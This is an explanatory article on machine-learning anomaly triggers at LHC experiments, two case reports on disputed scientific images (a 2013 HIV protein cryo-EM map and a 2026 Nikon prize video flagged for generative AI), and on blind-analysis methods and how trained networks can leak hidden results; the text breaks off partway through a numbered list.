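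AXOL1TL takes as input objects that other trigger electronics have already identified. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) lists them as 10 jets, four electrons or photons, four muons, and the missing transverse energy, an imbalance that can come from particles escaping undetected. The network receives the size and direction of each object's momentum.

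The first half of the network, the encoder, turns these numbers into eight bell curves, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, the second half reconstructs the event from values drawn from the curves. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction, and adds a further penalty for each curve:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is zero only if μ is 0 and σ is 1. The network therefore keeps the means close to zero for common events and moves them away only when that improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. In operation, the chip runs only the encoder and calculates the score as the sum of the eight squared means. If six of the means are zero, the score is 0.13 when the other two are 0.3 and −0.2, and 6.25 when they are 2 and −1.5.

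CICADA works earlier in the trigger, before other electronics have identified any jets or particles. Its input is an 18 by 14 grid of calorimeter energies, like a small image of the detector's cylinder unrolled. The anomaly score comes from the mean squared error of the reconstruction across the 252 cells.

The autoencoder that calculates this error has about 300,000 parameters, too many for the trigger's chips. Gerlach and colleagues describe how CICADA's developers use it as a "teacher" to train a "student" network of about 10,000 parameters. The student learns to predict the logarithm of the teacher's error directly from the grid, without reconstructing the picture.

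Both networks run on reconfigurable chips called field-programmable gate arrays. The developers train each network with the low-precision numbers that the chips use, convert the network into a circuit design, and check that the chip's scores match those from a software emulation bit for bit. CMS first tried AXOL1TL in a copy of the trigger that received the same live data but did not affect which events CMS kept.

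### Results from 2024 and 2025

The first full account of the system is the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). The networks take 50 to 80 nanoseconds per event. In 2024, they selected more than four billion events for storage. Almost 740 million of these were unique, meaning no other first-level algorithm would have accepted them. Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that these unique events took up less than one per cent of the first-level rate, or fewer than 1,000 events a second.

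That is little to give up for 740 million events that CMS would otherwise have lost. But conventional algorithms would have accepted the other selected events, more than four fifths of the total, anyway. Gandrakota's earlier description of the selection as tending to be "orthogonal" to the regular triggers now looks too generous.

Selected events also aren't always stored in full. CMS ran AXOL1TL with five thresholds. In the arrangement Gandrakota describes, events above the middle threshold went to a "scouting" stream, which keeps only minimal information about each event. Only events above the strictest threshold were fully reconstructed. The scouting record of a strange event might therefore lack the detail needed to explain it.

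Gandrakota estimates that AXOL1TL, running at 1,000 events a second, would improve the first stage's efficiency by 46 per cent for a hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson into four b quarks. The gain is relative, so if the other algorithms accepted 10 of every 100 such decays, adding AXOL1TL would raise the number to between 14 and 15.

CMS also looked for known particles among the selected events. Pairs of muons showed clear peaks at the masses of the J/ψ particle and the Z boson, and AXOL1TL had enriched the rarer, heavier Z more than the J/ψ. Vami takes this as evidence that a network without any model information concentrates on the events a physicist would find interesting. A simple preference for high momentum would produce the same result, because a Z boson gives its muons far more energy than a J/ψ usually does. The peaks show that the network doesn't select only detector noise, but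 not that it identifies anything new. The CMS Collaboration says physicists still have to analyse the new events statistically before drawing conclusions about physics.

In 2025, CMS switched to a fifth version of AXOL1TL. According to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, this version first extracts features from the event with an additional network, and scores the event by the squared reconstruction error instead of the encoder's means. At the same total rate, it was more efficient than the fourth version for most of the simulated signals tested. It also accepted a larger share of signal events than a conventional trigger on H_T, the sum of the jets' transverse momenta, while running at a lower rate. *Unsupervised Non-Parameterized Searches for Anomalous Events at CMS Using Wasserstein Normalizing Autoencoders* proposes another successor and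 reports better detection in preliminary studies.

The ATLAS experiment has a similar trigger called GELATO. One network runs in the first stage, and a simpler autoencoder checks the events it accepts. Giacalone gives the rates as 1 event a second after the first stage and 0.1 after the second, far below the targets of 500 and 10. ATLAS researchers have developed a second algorithm, NomAD, which combines an autoencoder with decision trees (Gupta, 2025).

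### Whether a signal hypothesis enters

Vami writes that "no signal hypothesis enters at any stage" because both CMS networks learn from zero-bias data. This is true in the sense that nobody trains the autoencoders on examples of a hypothetical new particle, but developers' choices still affect which new particles the trigger could find.

Developers choose both the inputs and the training examples for these triggers. AXOL1TL receives momenta and directions, so a particle that arrives late or decays some distance from the collision point looks ordinary if its momentum is ordinary. Zero-bias data contain almost no events with high scores, so CICADA's developers also train its student network on events known to score highly. In the study by Gerlach and colleagues, which used public CMS data, these events were simulated pairs of top quarks.

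Top quarks are known particles, and the teacher still determines each event's target score. The extra examples therefore affect which events the student scores accurately, but not what counts as anomalous. One experimental student reproduced the teacher's scores reasonably well on zero-bias data but poorly on top quarks, which Gerlach and colleagues attribute to too few high-scoring examples. The student could make similar errors on a new kind of event that resembles neither zero-bias data nor top quarks.

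Developers also compare versions of these triggers by their efficiency for simulated signals. If they keep the version that does best, those signals influence the design even though the network never trained on them. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that the training data, inputs and architecture each introduce some bias. Its networks tend to select events with many objects, a high H_T or a lot of missing momentum, and conventional triggers typically accept such events already.

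### Correcting the preference for high momentum

The preference arises because energetic events are rare in the training data, and a network trained to recognise common events will score them as anomalous. They are rare because, as *DECADE* (Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis, 2025) points out, the number of ordinary events falls sharply as momentum and the number of objects increase.

Squaring the error makes this worse. If an autoencoder reconstructs every jet's momentum with a 10 per cent error, a jet of 20 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) adds 2² = 4 to the squared error, whereas a jet of 200 GeV adds 20² = 400.

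DECADE corrects the score after the network has calculated it. Let x stand for the quantities that conventional triggers use, such as the momentum of the leading jet, and y for the anomaly score. The method estimates a separate threshold Y(x) for each x, such that the same small fraction q of ordinary events exceeds it everywhere. The corrected score is

y′ = y − Y(x)

and the trigger accepts an event if y′ is above zero.

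For example, suppose that one per cent of ordinary events with a 30 GeV leading jet score above 2, and one per cent of those with a 90 GeV leading jet score above 7. A fixed threshold of 5 would accept a 90 GeV event with a score of 6 and reject a 30 GeV event with a score of 3. The correction changes their scores to −1 and +1, which reverses the decisions because the 30 GeV event is more unusual for its jet momentum.

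To find Y(x), the method fits decision trees with an asymmetric penalty. For q = 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 for each unit by which a score exceeds the estimate and 0.01 for each unit by which it falls short. A small increase in the estimate reduces the penalty for scores above it and increases the penalty for scores below it. These effects balance when 99 times as many scores lie below the estimate as above it, and the estimate is then the required threshold.

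Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis tested DECADE on simulated ATLAS data with two conventional triggers, one for jets above 100 GeV and one for photons above 30 GeV. They added an anomaly trigger and set its rate of unique events at 1,350 a second. Without the correction, the trigger had to accept 1,620 events a second to reach that rate, so 83 per cent were unique. With the correction, it had to accept 1,420, of which 95 per cent were unique.

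The correction also made the trigger much better at accepting photon pairs with low mass, especially when the event contained no jets. It made the trigger slightly worse at accepting events with several jets and an H_T above 100 GeV. The method would add about 8 nanoseconds of calculation time and use less than one per cent of the chip, even if it did not run in parallel with the anomaly network.

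These results are a proof of principle. The simulated photons and jets had better resolution than a real first-level trigger can achieve, and the photon pairs came from a known process rather than a new particle. The 83 per cent also cannot be compared with the figure of less than a fifth at CMS, where an event counts as unique only if none of 141 conventional algorithms selects it.

An uncorrected score can still find some low-energy events. In *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026) found that their autoencoder accepted simulated signals below the H_T threshold, where the conventional trigger rejected almost everything. The CMS Collaboration likewise found unique events below its conventional thresholds. By accepting the same fraction of ordinary events at every momentum, DECADE would shift more of the available rate to low-energy events and leave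 less for energetic ones, so it also involves a choice about where to look.

### False bumps in a smooth background

A trigger that favours high momentum can create a false sign of a new particle, as well as miss events. Physicists often look for a new particle by calculating the combined mass of two jets, muons or photons in each event. Ordinary events give a spectrum that falls smoothly towards higher masses, and a new particle would add a bump at its own mass. A selection can also create such a bump if the fraction of events it keeps changes with mass, an effect called sculpting. The table uses invented numbers to show this effect when there is no new particle.

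| Mass range | Ordinary events | Kept by uneven cut | Left after uneven cut | Left after even 1% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16,000 | 0.1% | 16 | 160 |
| Second | 8,000 | 0.2% | 16 | 80 |
| Third | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 40 |
| Fourth | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 20 |
| Highest | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |

The uneven cut leaves a peak of 40 events in the third range. Anomaly scores risk creating such a peak because heavier pairs of particles tend to have more momentum, and so tend to score higher.

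The most direct test is to plot the mass spectrum of the selected events and look for unexpected structure. Gandrakota did this for several kinds of pairs in the AXOL1TL data and found no sign of sculpting, but calls the check preliminary. A peak like the one in the table is easier to rule out this way than a distortion of a few per cent, which could still matter in a search for a weak signal.

Physicists can also prevent sculpting in searches of stored data. Vami describes a CMS search for pairs of unusual jets. One of its methods sets a separate threshold at each mass to keep the same fraction of background events throughout. It uses the same mathematics as DECADE but applies it to mass instead of trigger quantities. The search also includes only pairs with a mass above 1,455 GeV, where the conventional triggers accept practically everything and so can't distort the spectrum. An anomaly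 trigger has no obvious equivalent to this cutoff, because two events with the same mass can have very different scores.

Five anomaly-detection methods found no excess above three standard deviations in that search. In tests with planted signals, all five were more sensitive than a general search for jet pairs but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal. In another test, a classifier trained without labels produced peaks near 175 and 80 GeV, which match the masses of the top quark and the W boson. There is no reason to expect sculpting to produce peaks at exactly those masses.

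### Auditing what a trigger discards

For an existing theory, physicists can estimate the trigger's losses without the discarded events. They simulate the collisions the theory predicts, run them through software that emulates the trigger, and count how many it accepts. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence against the theory if the trigger would accept 2 per cent of these collisions than if it would accept 90 per cent. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and CMS found differences between real and simulated zero-bias data when it evaluated its networks.

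Physicists cannot simulate a process that nobody has thought of. To find out whether a trigger is discarding such a process, they would have to examine the discarded collisions, and they have only a tiny sample of those. Suppose an experiment keeps 100 random collisions a second out of 40 million, or one in 400,000. A process that occurs once an hour would appear in that sample about once every 400,000 hours, or 46 years of uninterrupted running. Even then, one event among billions would be unlikely to attract attention.

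Emami and colleagues used a real zero-bias sample of 1.99 million events from one CMS run in 2016. If a process never appears in a sample of that size, physicists can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 1.5 of every million crossings. At 30 million crossings a second, it could still occur up to about 45 times a second. This calculation assumes that physicists would recognise the process if it appeared in the sample.

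Random samples are much better at showing how a trigger treats common events. They show what fraction it accepts at each momentum and whether that fraction changes over time. The number of simultaneous collisions falls during the hours that a beam circulates. In simulations by Emami and colleagues, the anomaly trigger's acceptance rate fell along with this number, even though their network received a measure of it as an input. The trigger also accepted a shrinking share of simulated signals. Adjusting the thresholds automatically to keep the rate steady increased the total signal collected by up to 70 per cent. The CMS Collaboration says its own networks need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining for similar reasons.

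Conventional triggers that overlap with the anomaly trigger provide a richer sample of rare events. If a muon trigger has stored 10,000 events with top quarks, physicists can calculate the anomaly score for each one. If 3,000 exceed the threshold, the anomaly trigger is 30 per cent efficient for top-quark events that pass the muon trigger. The efficiency may be different for other top-quark events, and this check provides no information about events that both triggers reject.

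If two triggers made independent decisions, their overlap would give an estimate of how many events both had missed. Suppose AXOL1TL accepts 100 events of some kind, CICADA accepts 50, and 25 of these are the same events. CICADA has then accepted a quarter of AXOL1TL's events. If it also accepts a quarter of all such events, there must be 200 in total, 75 of which both triggers missed. But both networks tend to select events with many objects, so they probably miss many of the same events with few objects, and the real number missed would be higher.

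A third kind of audit keeps a little information about many more events. Scouting does this for events that pass the first stage, so it can show what the software stage would have lost but not what the first stage rejected. To cover those losses, an experiment would have to record a summary of every crossing. A summary of AXOL1TL's inputs would take roughly 114 bytes, for 19 objects with three numbers each at two bytes per number. At 30 million crossings a second, that is about 3.4 gigabytes a second, compared with the petabyte a second that the collisions produce. Physicists could then search the rejected events for a bump or apply a newer network to them. They still couldn't find a process whose only unusual feature was missing from the summary.

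ALICE, the LHC experiment that specialises in collisions of heavy nuclei, already records data from every collision, according to the SMARTHEP Network. Its collision rates, about 50,000 a second for lead nuclei, are far lower than those at CMS. It still has to reduce the data within each event. Giacalone describes a network that does this by removing clusters of signals unlikely to belong to a particle's track, which cuts the number of stored clusters by up to 18 per cent. ALICE checked that the mass peaks of three known particles stayed the same. This is good evidence that the network preserves the tracks of those particles' decay products, but if a new particle left an unusual track, the network could remove its clusters without changing any of the three peaks.

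## Case reports: the HIV protein dispute of 2013 and the Nikon prize video of 2026

Physicists who doubt a trigger's decision cannot go back to the collision it rejected. Doubts about a microscope image are easier to settle if the people who made it release their raw data. Access to such data was central to a 2013 dispute over the structure of an HIV protein, which did not involve AI, and to a 2026 dispute over a prize-winning video that did.

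### An empty space in an HIV protein

HIV uses spikes on its surface to enter human cells. Each spike, called an envelope trimer, consists of three copies each of the proteins gp120 and gp41, which an enzyme cuts from a longer precursor. The spike is the only target for antibodies that neutralise the virus, so vaccine researchers wanted to know its structure. *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), by Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and colleagues, described a cryo-EM map of the uncut precursor at about 11 Å. In the map, the proteins formed a cage around an empty space. In June 2013, the team published a sharper map, at about 6 Å, in PNAS.

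PNAS then published three critiques. van Heel (2013), in *Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise*, pointed out that the team repeatedly called its methods "reference-free" and "gold standard" but did not explain in either paper how it had selected the particles from the micrographs. Henderson suggested that experimenters could sincerely believe they had recorded their particles when they had recorded noise. Sriram Subramaniam objected that the images showed no recognisable structures, and Heymann (2015), in *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, later reported the same after inspecting them himself. Subramaniam's group at the US National Cancer Institute was about to publish a conflicting structure, so he knew the protein well but also had a stake in the outcome.

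The suspected cause was template bias during particle picking. The template was an ordinary image of a protein, and no neural network was involved.

### The authors' answer

Mao, Luis Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski defended their structures in a joint reply to the three critics. That September, in *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs* (2013), they had already accepted that a template can pick out noise but argued that a second, different calculation would expose it. After picking the patches, they aligned them by maximum likelihood, the weighted approach that RELION also uses, without using the template as the starting point. If a clear structure still emerged, they took this as strong evidence of a real signal.

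They tested the method on micrographs without protein. They used one view of their 11 Å HIV map as the template and picked 4,485 patches from simulated noise and 4,591 from real images of frozen buffer solution. In one test on the simulated noise, they started the alignment from a randomly chosen patch, and the average still looked like noise after more than 3,000 rounds. They also simulated micrographs of an influenza protein and reported that the method could find and verify particles at signal-to-noise ratios as low as 0.002.

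The noise test is weaker evidence than it looks. Mao and colleagues reported that a plain average of the picked patches, before any alignment, reproduced the template. The patches therefore contained an imprint of the template, which an alignment that started from noise failed to bring out. That alignment might have succeeded with more patches, and one of the image stacks the team later released was about 28 times larger. When Balanov and colleagues ran RELION on 200,000 patches of pure noise, it recovered the shapes of the picking templates.

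The two calculations are also less different than the argument requires. If the noise is Gaussian, the likelihood that a patch y contains a reference t at shift r is proportional to

exp(⟨y, Sᵣt⟩/σ²)

The term in brackets is the same kind of correlation that a template picker uses, so a noise patch that happens to correlate well with the template will also have a relatively high likelihood of containing it.

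### What the raw data showed

Very little of the raw data was public when the critiques appeared. *HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer micrographs* (2013), an entry in EMPIAR, the public archive for electron microscope images, shows that the team deposited ten pairs of micrographs in August 2013. The team added two stacks of selected patches, one of 124,478 and one of 670,023, in February 2014, and the full set of 4,683 micrograph pairs only in 2015. Subramaniam's group, by contrast, released 3,755 micrographs a week after publishing its own structure.

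Other researchers can test whether the selected patches contain a molecule using the patches alone, but they need the whole micrographs to pick particles again without the template or to see what the original selection left out.

Heymann tested the smaller stack by aligning its patches to the published map, aligning the same number of computer-generated noise images to the same map, and comparing the resolution of the results. Noise aligned to a map will reproduce it, so the test was whether the real images did any better. Images of two other samples, a large protein from a limpet and a virus that infects marine bacteria, clearly did, but the HIV patches did not. With 100,000 images, the patches and the noise gave indistinguishable FSC curves, both consistent with the claimed resolution of about 6 Å.

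Two further results supported the same conclusion. Heymann could not tell whether the molecules were supposed to be lighter or darker than their surroundings, so he also aligned the patches to a negative of the map. The negative worked just as well, although real molecules should have matched one version better than the other. He then aligned the patches using only detail coarser than 20 Å. If the patches had contained the molecule, aligning its coarse shape should also have brought out finer detail, but the resolution never got better than 18 Å.

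The patches did give better results than noise when Heymann used fewer than 100 images. He suggests this was because real micrographs have less power in fine detail than his artificial noise. He considers whether a better algorithm could find a structure in the patches, but thinks it highly unlikely that standard methods would miss every trace of one. His results are strong evidence that the map did not come from a signal in these patches, but they do not show which step of the original processing produced it.

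### Comparison with later structures

Three papers published in late October 2013 described a different structure for the protein. According to their abstract on Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of molecules, Subramaniam's group found three gp41 helices at the core of the trimer, where Mao's team had reported a void. Lyumkis, Julien and colleagues published a cryo-EM map at 5.8 Å, and a related team solved the structure by X-ray crystallography. Grant reported at the time, in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work*, that the three structures were similar and that some scientists had called for the PNAS paper's retraction. The crystal structure is especially useful support because crystallographers do not have to pick faint particles out of noisy images.

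However, the samples differed. Mao's team studied the uncut precursor with nothing attached. Lyumkis and colleagues used a soluble version that had been cut and stabilised, and both they and Subramaniam's group attached antibodies. The difference could matter, because *The HIV glycan shield as a target for broadly neutralizing antibodies* describes uncut trimers whose gp120 parts splay away from the core. But Sarkar, Bale and colleagues (2018), in *Structure of a cleavage-independent HIV Env recapitulates the glycoprotein architecture*, found that a trimer engineered to do without the cut has the same architecture as the natural cut one.

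In 2023, Mao's and Sodroski's laboratories published near-atomic structures of cut trimers in *Asymmetric conformations of cleaved HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimers* and found them more tightly packed than uncut ones. A critic who relied only on the other groups' structures would have to show that cutting the protein could not account for the void. Heymann's test avoids this problem because it does not require knowing the correct structure.

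### The Nikon prize video

In mid-September 2026, Nikon announced the winner of Small World in Motion, its annual competition for videos taken through a microscope. The winning video, by the optical engineer Ning Xu, was said to show cilia, the tiny hairs that clear mucus from the airways, beating abnormally. The cilia reportedly came from a child with primary ciliary dyskinesia, a rare genetic disease. PetaPixel's *These 16 Nikon Small World in Motion Winners Show Dynamics of Nature* (2026) reported that Xu had used a form of super-resolution microscopy that controls the light precisely to record fast movement without harming the cells.

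Biologists began to object after Nikon posted the video on LinkedIn. Edward Phelps of the University of Florida wrote that "purple structures pop in and out of existence" and that green cilia appeared from nowhere and were the wrong size, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon 'Re-Reviewing' Winner of Small World in Motion Contest After AI Accusation* (2026). Robert Hirst, who leads a British centre for diagnosing the disease, said he knew immediately that the video was fabricated because the cells and cilia looked nothing like those of patients. Ian Donovan, a doctoral student in Texas, checked the video with Google's Gemini and reported that the footage contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated content.

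Xu acknowledged using AI but denied that it had produced the recording. He wrote that "AI was not used to generate the experimental movie, the cilia, or their motion", according to CNN's *Winner of Nikon microscopy photo contest faces criticism over AI usage*. He said he had applied it afterwards to the reconstructed greyscale data, to tell similarly shaped structures apart and colour them. He also distinguished images that support a scientific claim from visualisations that communicate the beauty of data. A fuller description of the optics and an analysis of the motion were being prepared for publication, he said.

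By 1 October, Nikon was reviewing the entry again, and Xu had sent it documentation of his equipment and processing. On 9 October, Nikon withdrew the prize because the video had broken the contest's rules on generative AI. The new winner was Nguyen Nam Nhat's video of a roundworm and a single-celled organism. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Nikon said it had judged only whether the video met the rules, not Xu's reputation, scientific contributions or intentions. Nikon did not explain how it distinguishes editing with AI from generating with AI.

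Some news reports claimed more than Nikon did. ČT24's *Vítězné video v prestižní soutěži vytvořila AI. Organizátoři změnili žebříček* reported that an investigation had shown that AI created the cilia's motion. The Nikon statement it quotes says only that the video did not comply with the rules.

### What remains undetermined

Nikon's decision leaves open whether there was a genuine recording of a patient's cilia and, if so, how much the AI changed it. If Xu had used a Google model to colour real footage, the coloured version might carry the same watermark as a fully generated video. The watermark is therefore good evidence that a Google model processed the file, provided Donovan's check was reliable, but weak evidence about what the model did.

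The structures that appeared and vanished could also have more than one explanation. Real cilia can move in and out of a microscope's narrow plane of focus. A generative model that colours each frame separately can redraw the same smudge differently from one frame to the next, which would add false structures to genuine footage even if the user had asked only for colour. In that case, Xu could have described his intentions accurately and still have been wrong about the result.

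Scientists repeatedly asked Xu to share the raw greyscale video, which would allow a direct test of whether the AI had only added colour. If it had, removing the colour from each frame should restore the original pattern of light and dark, apart from changes in overall brightness. If a coloured frame showed a cilium that was missing from the greyscale frame, the AI must have added it. By 9 October, the press had reported that the documentation was sent to Nikon, but not that the recording had been made public. Even the greyscale video might not settle disputes about the finest details, because Xu described it as already reconstructed. To check those details, other researchers would also need the camera's original exposures and the software that combined them.

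Nikon withdrew the prize in less than four weeks, whereas Heymann published his test almost two years after the PNAS paper. Contest organizers can disqualify a video for the way it was made without finding out whether the cilia were real. Structural biologists could not settle the HIV dispute that way, because they needed to know whether the map was right.

### When experts recognise an error

In both cases, outsiders became suspicious because they knew what they should have seen. Hirst had spent two decades diagnosing the disease, and Subramaniam had his own structure of the HIV protein. Experts can apply this kind of knowledge quickly and without the cooperation of the accused, but it would also lead them to reject a result that was surprising but correct. The 2023 study of HIV trimers, for example, found asymmetric shapes, whereas Heymann's test had treated the protein as having threefold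 symmetry. A reviewer who rejected every map without this symmetry would have rejected the 2023 finding too.

Raw data can resolve this difficulty because they let other researchers check whether an unexpected feature was in the recording, not just whether it looks plausible. But the data must come from a stage before the disputed processing. A stack of patches already selected with a template can't show what a different selection would have found, and Xu's coloured video can't show what the AI changed.

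Experts also miss errors that look right. If the HIV template had contained three central helices instead of a void, the same noise would have produced a map that agreed with the other groups' structures, and fewer people would have had a reason to examine the images. Both disputes also concerned unusually prominent work, since one involved a major vaccine target and the other the winner of an international competition.

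Such cases therefore cannot show how often similar errors occur. Ten known disputes could mean that experts caught all of ten errors, or one per cent of 1,000. Estimating the rate would require checking results that nobody has challenged. Heymann designed his test for maps already in the public archive, so researchers could apply it to a random sample, but only where the laboratories have also deposited the particle images.

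## Blind analysis: hiding the answer from people and from models

In the HIV dispute, Henderson suggested that experimenters could sincerely believe they had recorded a protein when they had recorded noise. Particle physicists limit the influence of such beliefs with blind analysis, in which analysts fix their methods before they can see the result. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* recounts an early example, Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, published in 1933. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish.

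### When analysts stop looking for errors

Every analysis includes arbitrary choices. A physicist might find that energy thresholds of 20 and 25 GeV work equally well, but each selects a slightly different set of events and so gives a slightly different result. Someone who compares the results before choosing may favour the expected one without meaning to. Roodman estimates that this bias can be as large as the statistical uncertainty.

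Bias can also arise when every correction is justified. Suppose the true value is 10, earlier experiments found 8, and a new analysis contains one bug that adds 1 and another that subtracts 2. The first result is 9, which disagrees with the earlier experiments, so the team looks for a mistake. It fixes the bug that adds 1, and the result becomes 8. That matches the earlier experiments, so the team stops looking and the other bug remains.

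*Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (Baxter, Bloch and colleagues, 2021) defines experimenter bias to include the decision to stop searching for errors. It notes that new measurements in the history of physics have often clustered around earlier ones instead of the value accepted today.

Strange results attract scrutiny, as happened in the KATRIN experiment, which measures the mass of neutrinos. *Sterile-neutrino search based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (2025) reports that one measurement campaign unexpectedly showed signs of a new kind of neutrino at 99.98 per cent confidence. The other campaigns did not, and the team found an error in how it had combined the data. It then had to re-evaluate its neutrino-mass analysis, which used the same data. The team might have missed the error if the result had been unremarkable.

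### The hidden box

If physicists know where in their data a new signal would appear, they can hide the events in that region. DarkSide-50, a detector containing 46 kilograms of liquid argon in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, looked for dark matter particles. Astronomers infer this unseen matter from its gravity. A dark matter particle striking an argon nucleus should produce a flash that releases most of its light within 90 nanoseconds. Most ordinary radiation strikes electrons instead and produces a slower flash. A signal would therefore fall in a known region on a plot of a flash's brightness against the share of its light released in the first 90 nanoseconds.

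*DarkSide-50 532-day Dark Matter Search with Low-Radioactivity Argon* (Agnes, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team hid this region. A program replaced the detector readings of every event in a box with −1. The box was larger than any likely search region, so the analysts could also choose the final boundaries blind. The program also hid a random one in 50,000 of all events, because the analysts might otherwise have worked out the number of candidates by counting the hidden events.

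The team decided in advance to accept 0.1 expected background events in the final search region, which kept the chance of seeing any below 10 per cent. The hardest background to remove came from events in which a slow argon flash coincided with a fast flash from the detector's Teflon walls. The analysts adjusted their simulation of this background using calibration data and other visible events, then made no further changes to it.

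The team then uncovered the data in two regions beside the search region. The simulation had predicted 13.3 events in one and 8.7 in the other, and the team found 24 and 9. The total was 1.5 times the prediction, so the team multiplied its background estimate by 1.5. It then drew the final boundary, with a total expected background of 0.09 ± 0.04 events.

To unblind the data, the team changed the files' access permissions and ran the finished code. No events remained in the search region. Neutron cuts had removed the last two, but the team had carried those cuts over almost unchanged from an earlier analysis, so nobody could have tuned them to remove these events.

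The neighbouring regions revealed a fault in the simulation early enough to allow for it. Baxter and colleagues warn that a rare background confined to the hidden region can stay undiscovered until the box is opened. Roodman notes that physicists searching for a particle of unknown mass do not know where to put the box.

### The hidden offset

Analysts measuring a single number precisely need to see all their data, so they hide the answer by adding a secret amount to it. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast a muon's spin turns in a magnetic field relative to its direction of travel. The Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, predicts this rate, so a difference between the measurement and the prediction could point to unknown particles.

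*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment ran its detector electronics from a clock with a secret frequency. The nominal frequency was 40 megahertz, but the true frequency was between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz. That range is 50 parts per million wide, about 400 times the final uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the frequency.

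Five teams analysed the data, and each added a further secret offset in software. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that each team chose a phrase, which a program converted into an offset of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction without showing it to the team. The teams therefore couldn't steer their results towards one another's. After independent reviewers had checked the analyses, the teams switched to a common secret offset and compared their results. In the 2021 analysis, the collaboration removed the last offsets only after deciding to publish.

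An offset preserves differences. A team could see that a new correction moved its result by 0.1 parts per million, but not whether it moved towards the theory. The KTeV experiment, which studied the decays of particles called kaons, also concealed the direction of each change:

displayed value = ±(true result) + C

Both the sign and the constant C were secret. With a minus sign and C = 30, a result of 10 appears as 20, and an increase to 11 appears as a fall to 19.

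A graph can reveal a result even when its numerical value is hidden. The BABAR experiment measured a difference between matter and antimatter that anyone could see by comparing two curves. Roodman describes how the team reversed one curve and shifted both by a secret amount, so that analysts could look for faults without seeing the difference.

### Blinding a map of the sky

*A blinding solution for inference from astronomical data* (Sellentin, 2019) explains that most astronomical data can't be blinded by hiding one region, because the relevant information is spread over the whole data set. This is true of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the gravity of matter in front of them, which helps astronomers infer how much matter the universe contains and how clumpy it is. Planting false signals also works poorly, because astronomers remember what their part of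 the sky looks like.

Analysts can instead make the data resemble those from a different universe. *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025) calculates the expected measurements for a reference universe and for one with randomly chosen properties, then shifts the real data by the difference. The analysts can still test whether the data are consistent, but any properties they infer will be wrong by an unknown amount.

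*Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) used a similar transformation and also concealed the inferred properties. When the data failed the tests the team had set for unblinding, the team reviewed most of its software and repeated the blind inference three times. It eventually dropped one group of foreground galaxies, and the data passed. Since nobody knew the answer, the team could not have dropped the galaxies to get a result it preferred. A comparison after unblinding showed that leaving them out had made no meaningful difference to the result.

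Sellentin's own method leaves the data unchanged and alters the covariance matrix, a table of how the errors in different measurements are related. In a real survey, this shifted the inferred clumpiness by about 1.5 standard deviations, while plots of the data and the fit looked almost the same. An accidental mistake in the matrix could cause a similar shift, and blinding would not reveal it.

### How a trained network can undo the blinding

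A network can be trained on data that its developers have hidden from themselves. Suppose a new particle has left 50 events in a hidden box, and an anomaly detector trains on all the recorded events, including those 50. The detector may learn to treat them as normal.

*Mono-Z Dark Matter Search with Neural Spline Flows* (2026) avoids this by training its background networks only on collisions with less than 50 GeV of missing transverse energy and looking for dark matter only above that limit. But the networks then score events unlike any in their training data, so a high anomaly score may simply reflect energy outside the training range.

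People can also leak the answer into a network by choosing the version whose output on the hidden data looks best. In *Search for a Heavy-philic W' Boson using Proton-Proton Collisions* (2025), which used the ATLAS detector, the team hid the network's output for real events in both regions where the particle might appear. They chose the network's design and settings using only simulations and an artificial data set in which every count equals its expected value. They kept the data visible in a control region with almost no possible signal so they could check their simulation of ordinary events.

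Removing a variable does not hide it if the network can calculate it from the others. For example, the mass m of a particle that decays into two photons follows from their energies and the angle θ between them:

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

Two photons of 62.5 GeV flying in opposite directions have a combined mass of 125 GeV, the mass of the Higgs boson. A network that receives the photons' energies and directions can therefore learn to favour events near the mass of the simulated signals it trained on, and its selection can create a peak there. Developers can check whether the permitted inputs reveal the hidden quantity, in this case the mass, by training a separate network to predict it from them.

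A language model's training data can include the answer that a blind analysis is meant to hide. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an analysis by AI agents whose result was compared with a published reference only after the configuration was fixed. This is the right order, but withholding the paper would not make the analysis blind if the underlying model had been trained on the published result.

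Retraining a network after unblinding is riskier than making an ordinary correction. *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) had to repeat its inference with a corrected estimate of the galaxies' distances because of a bug found after unblinding, but it could state exactly what had changed and that all its other choices had stayed the same. Retraining usually changes all of a network's weights, and even a different random starting point can alter the result. If such results scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, analysts who retrain five times and keep the highest result will raise it by about 0.58 on average, even if each network is equally good.

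### An order of work for trained models

A team can prevent most of these leaks by working in this order:

1. Choose the hidden region or offset before training, and give the key to someone outside the analysis.
2. Check whether the permitted inputs reveal the hidden quantity.
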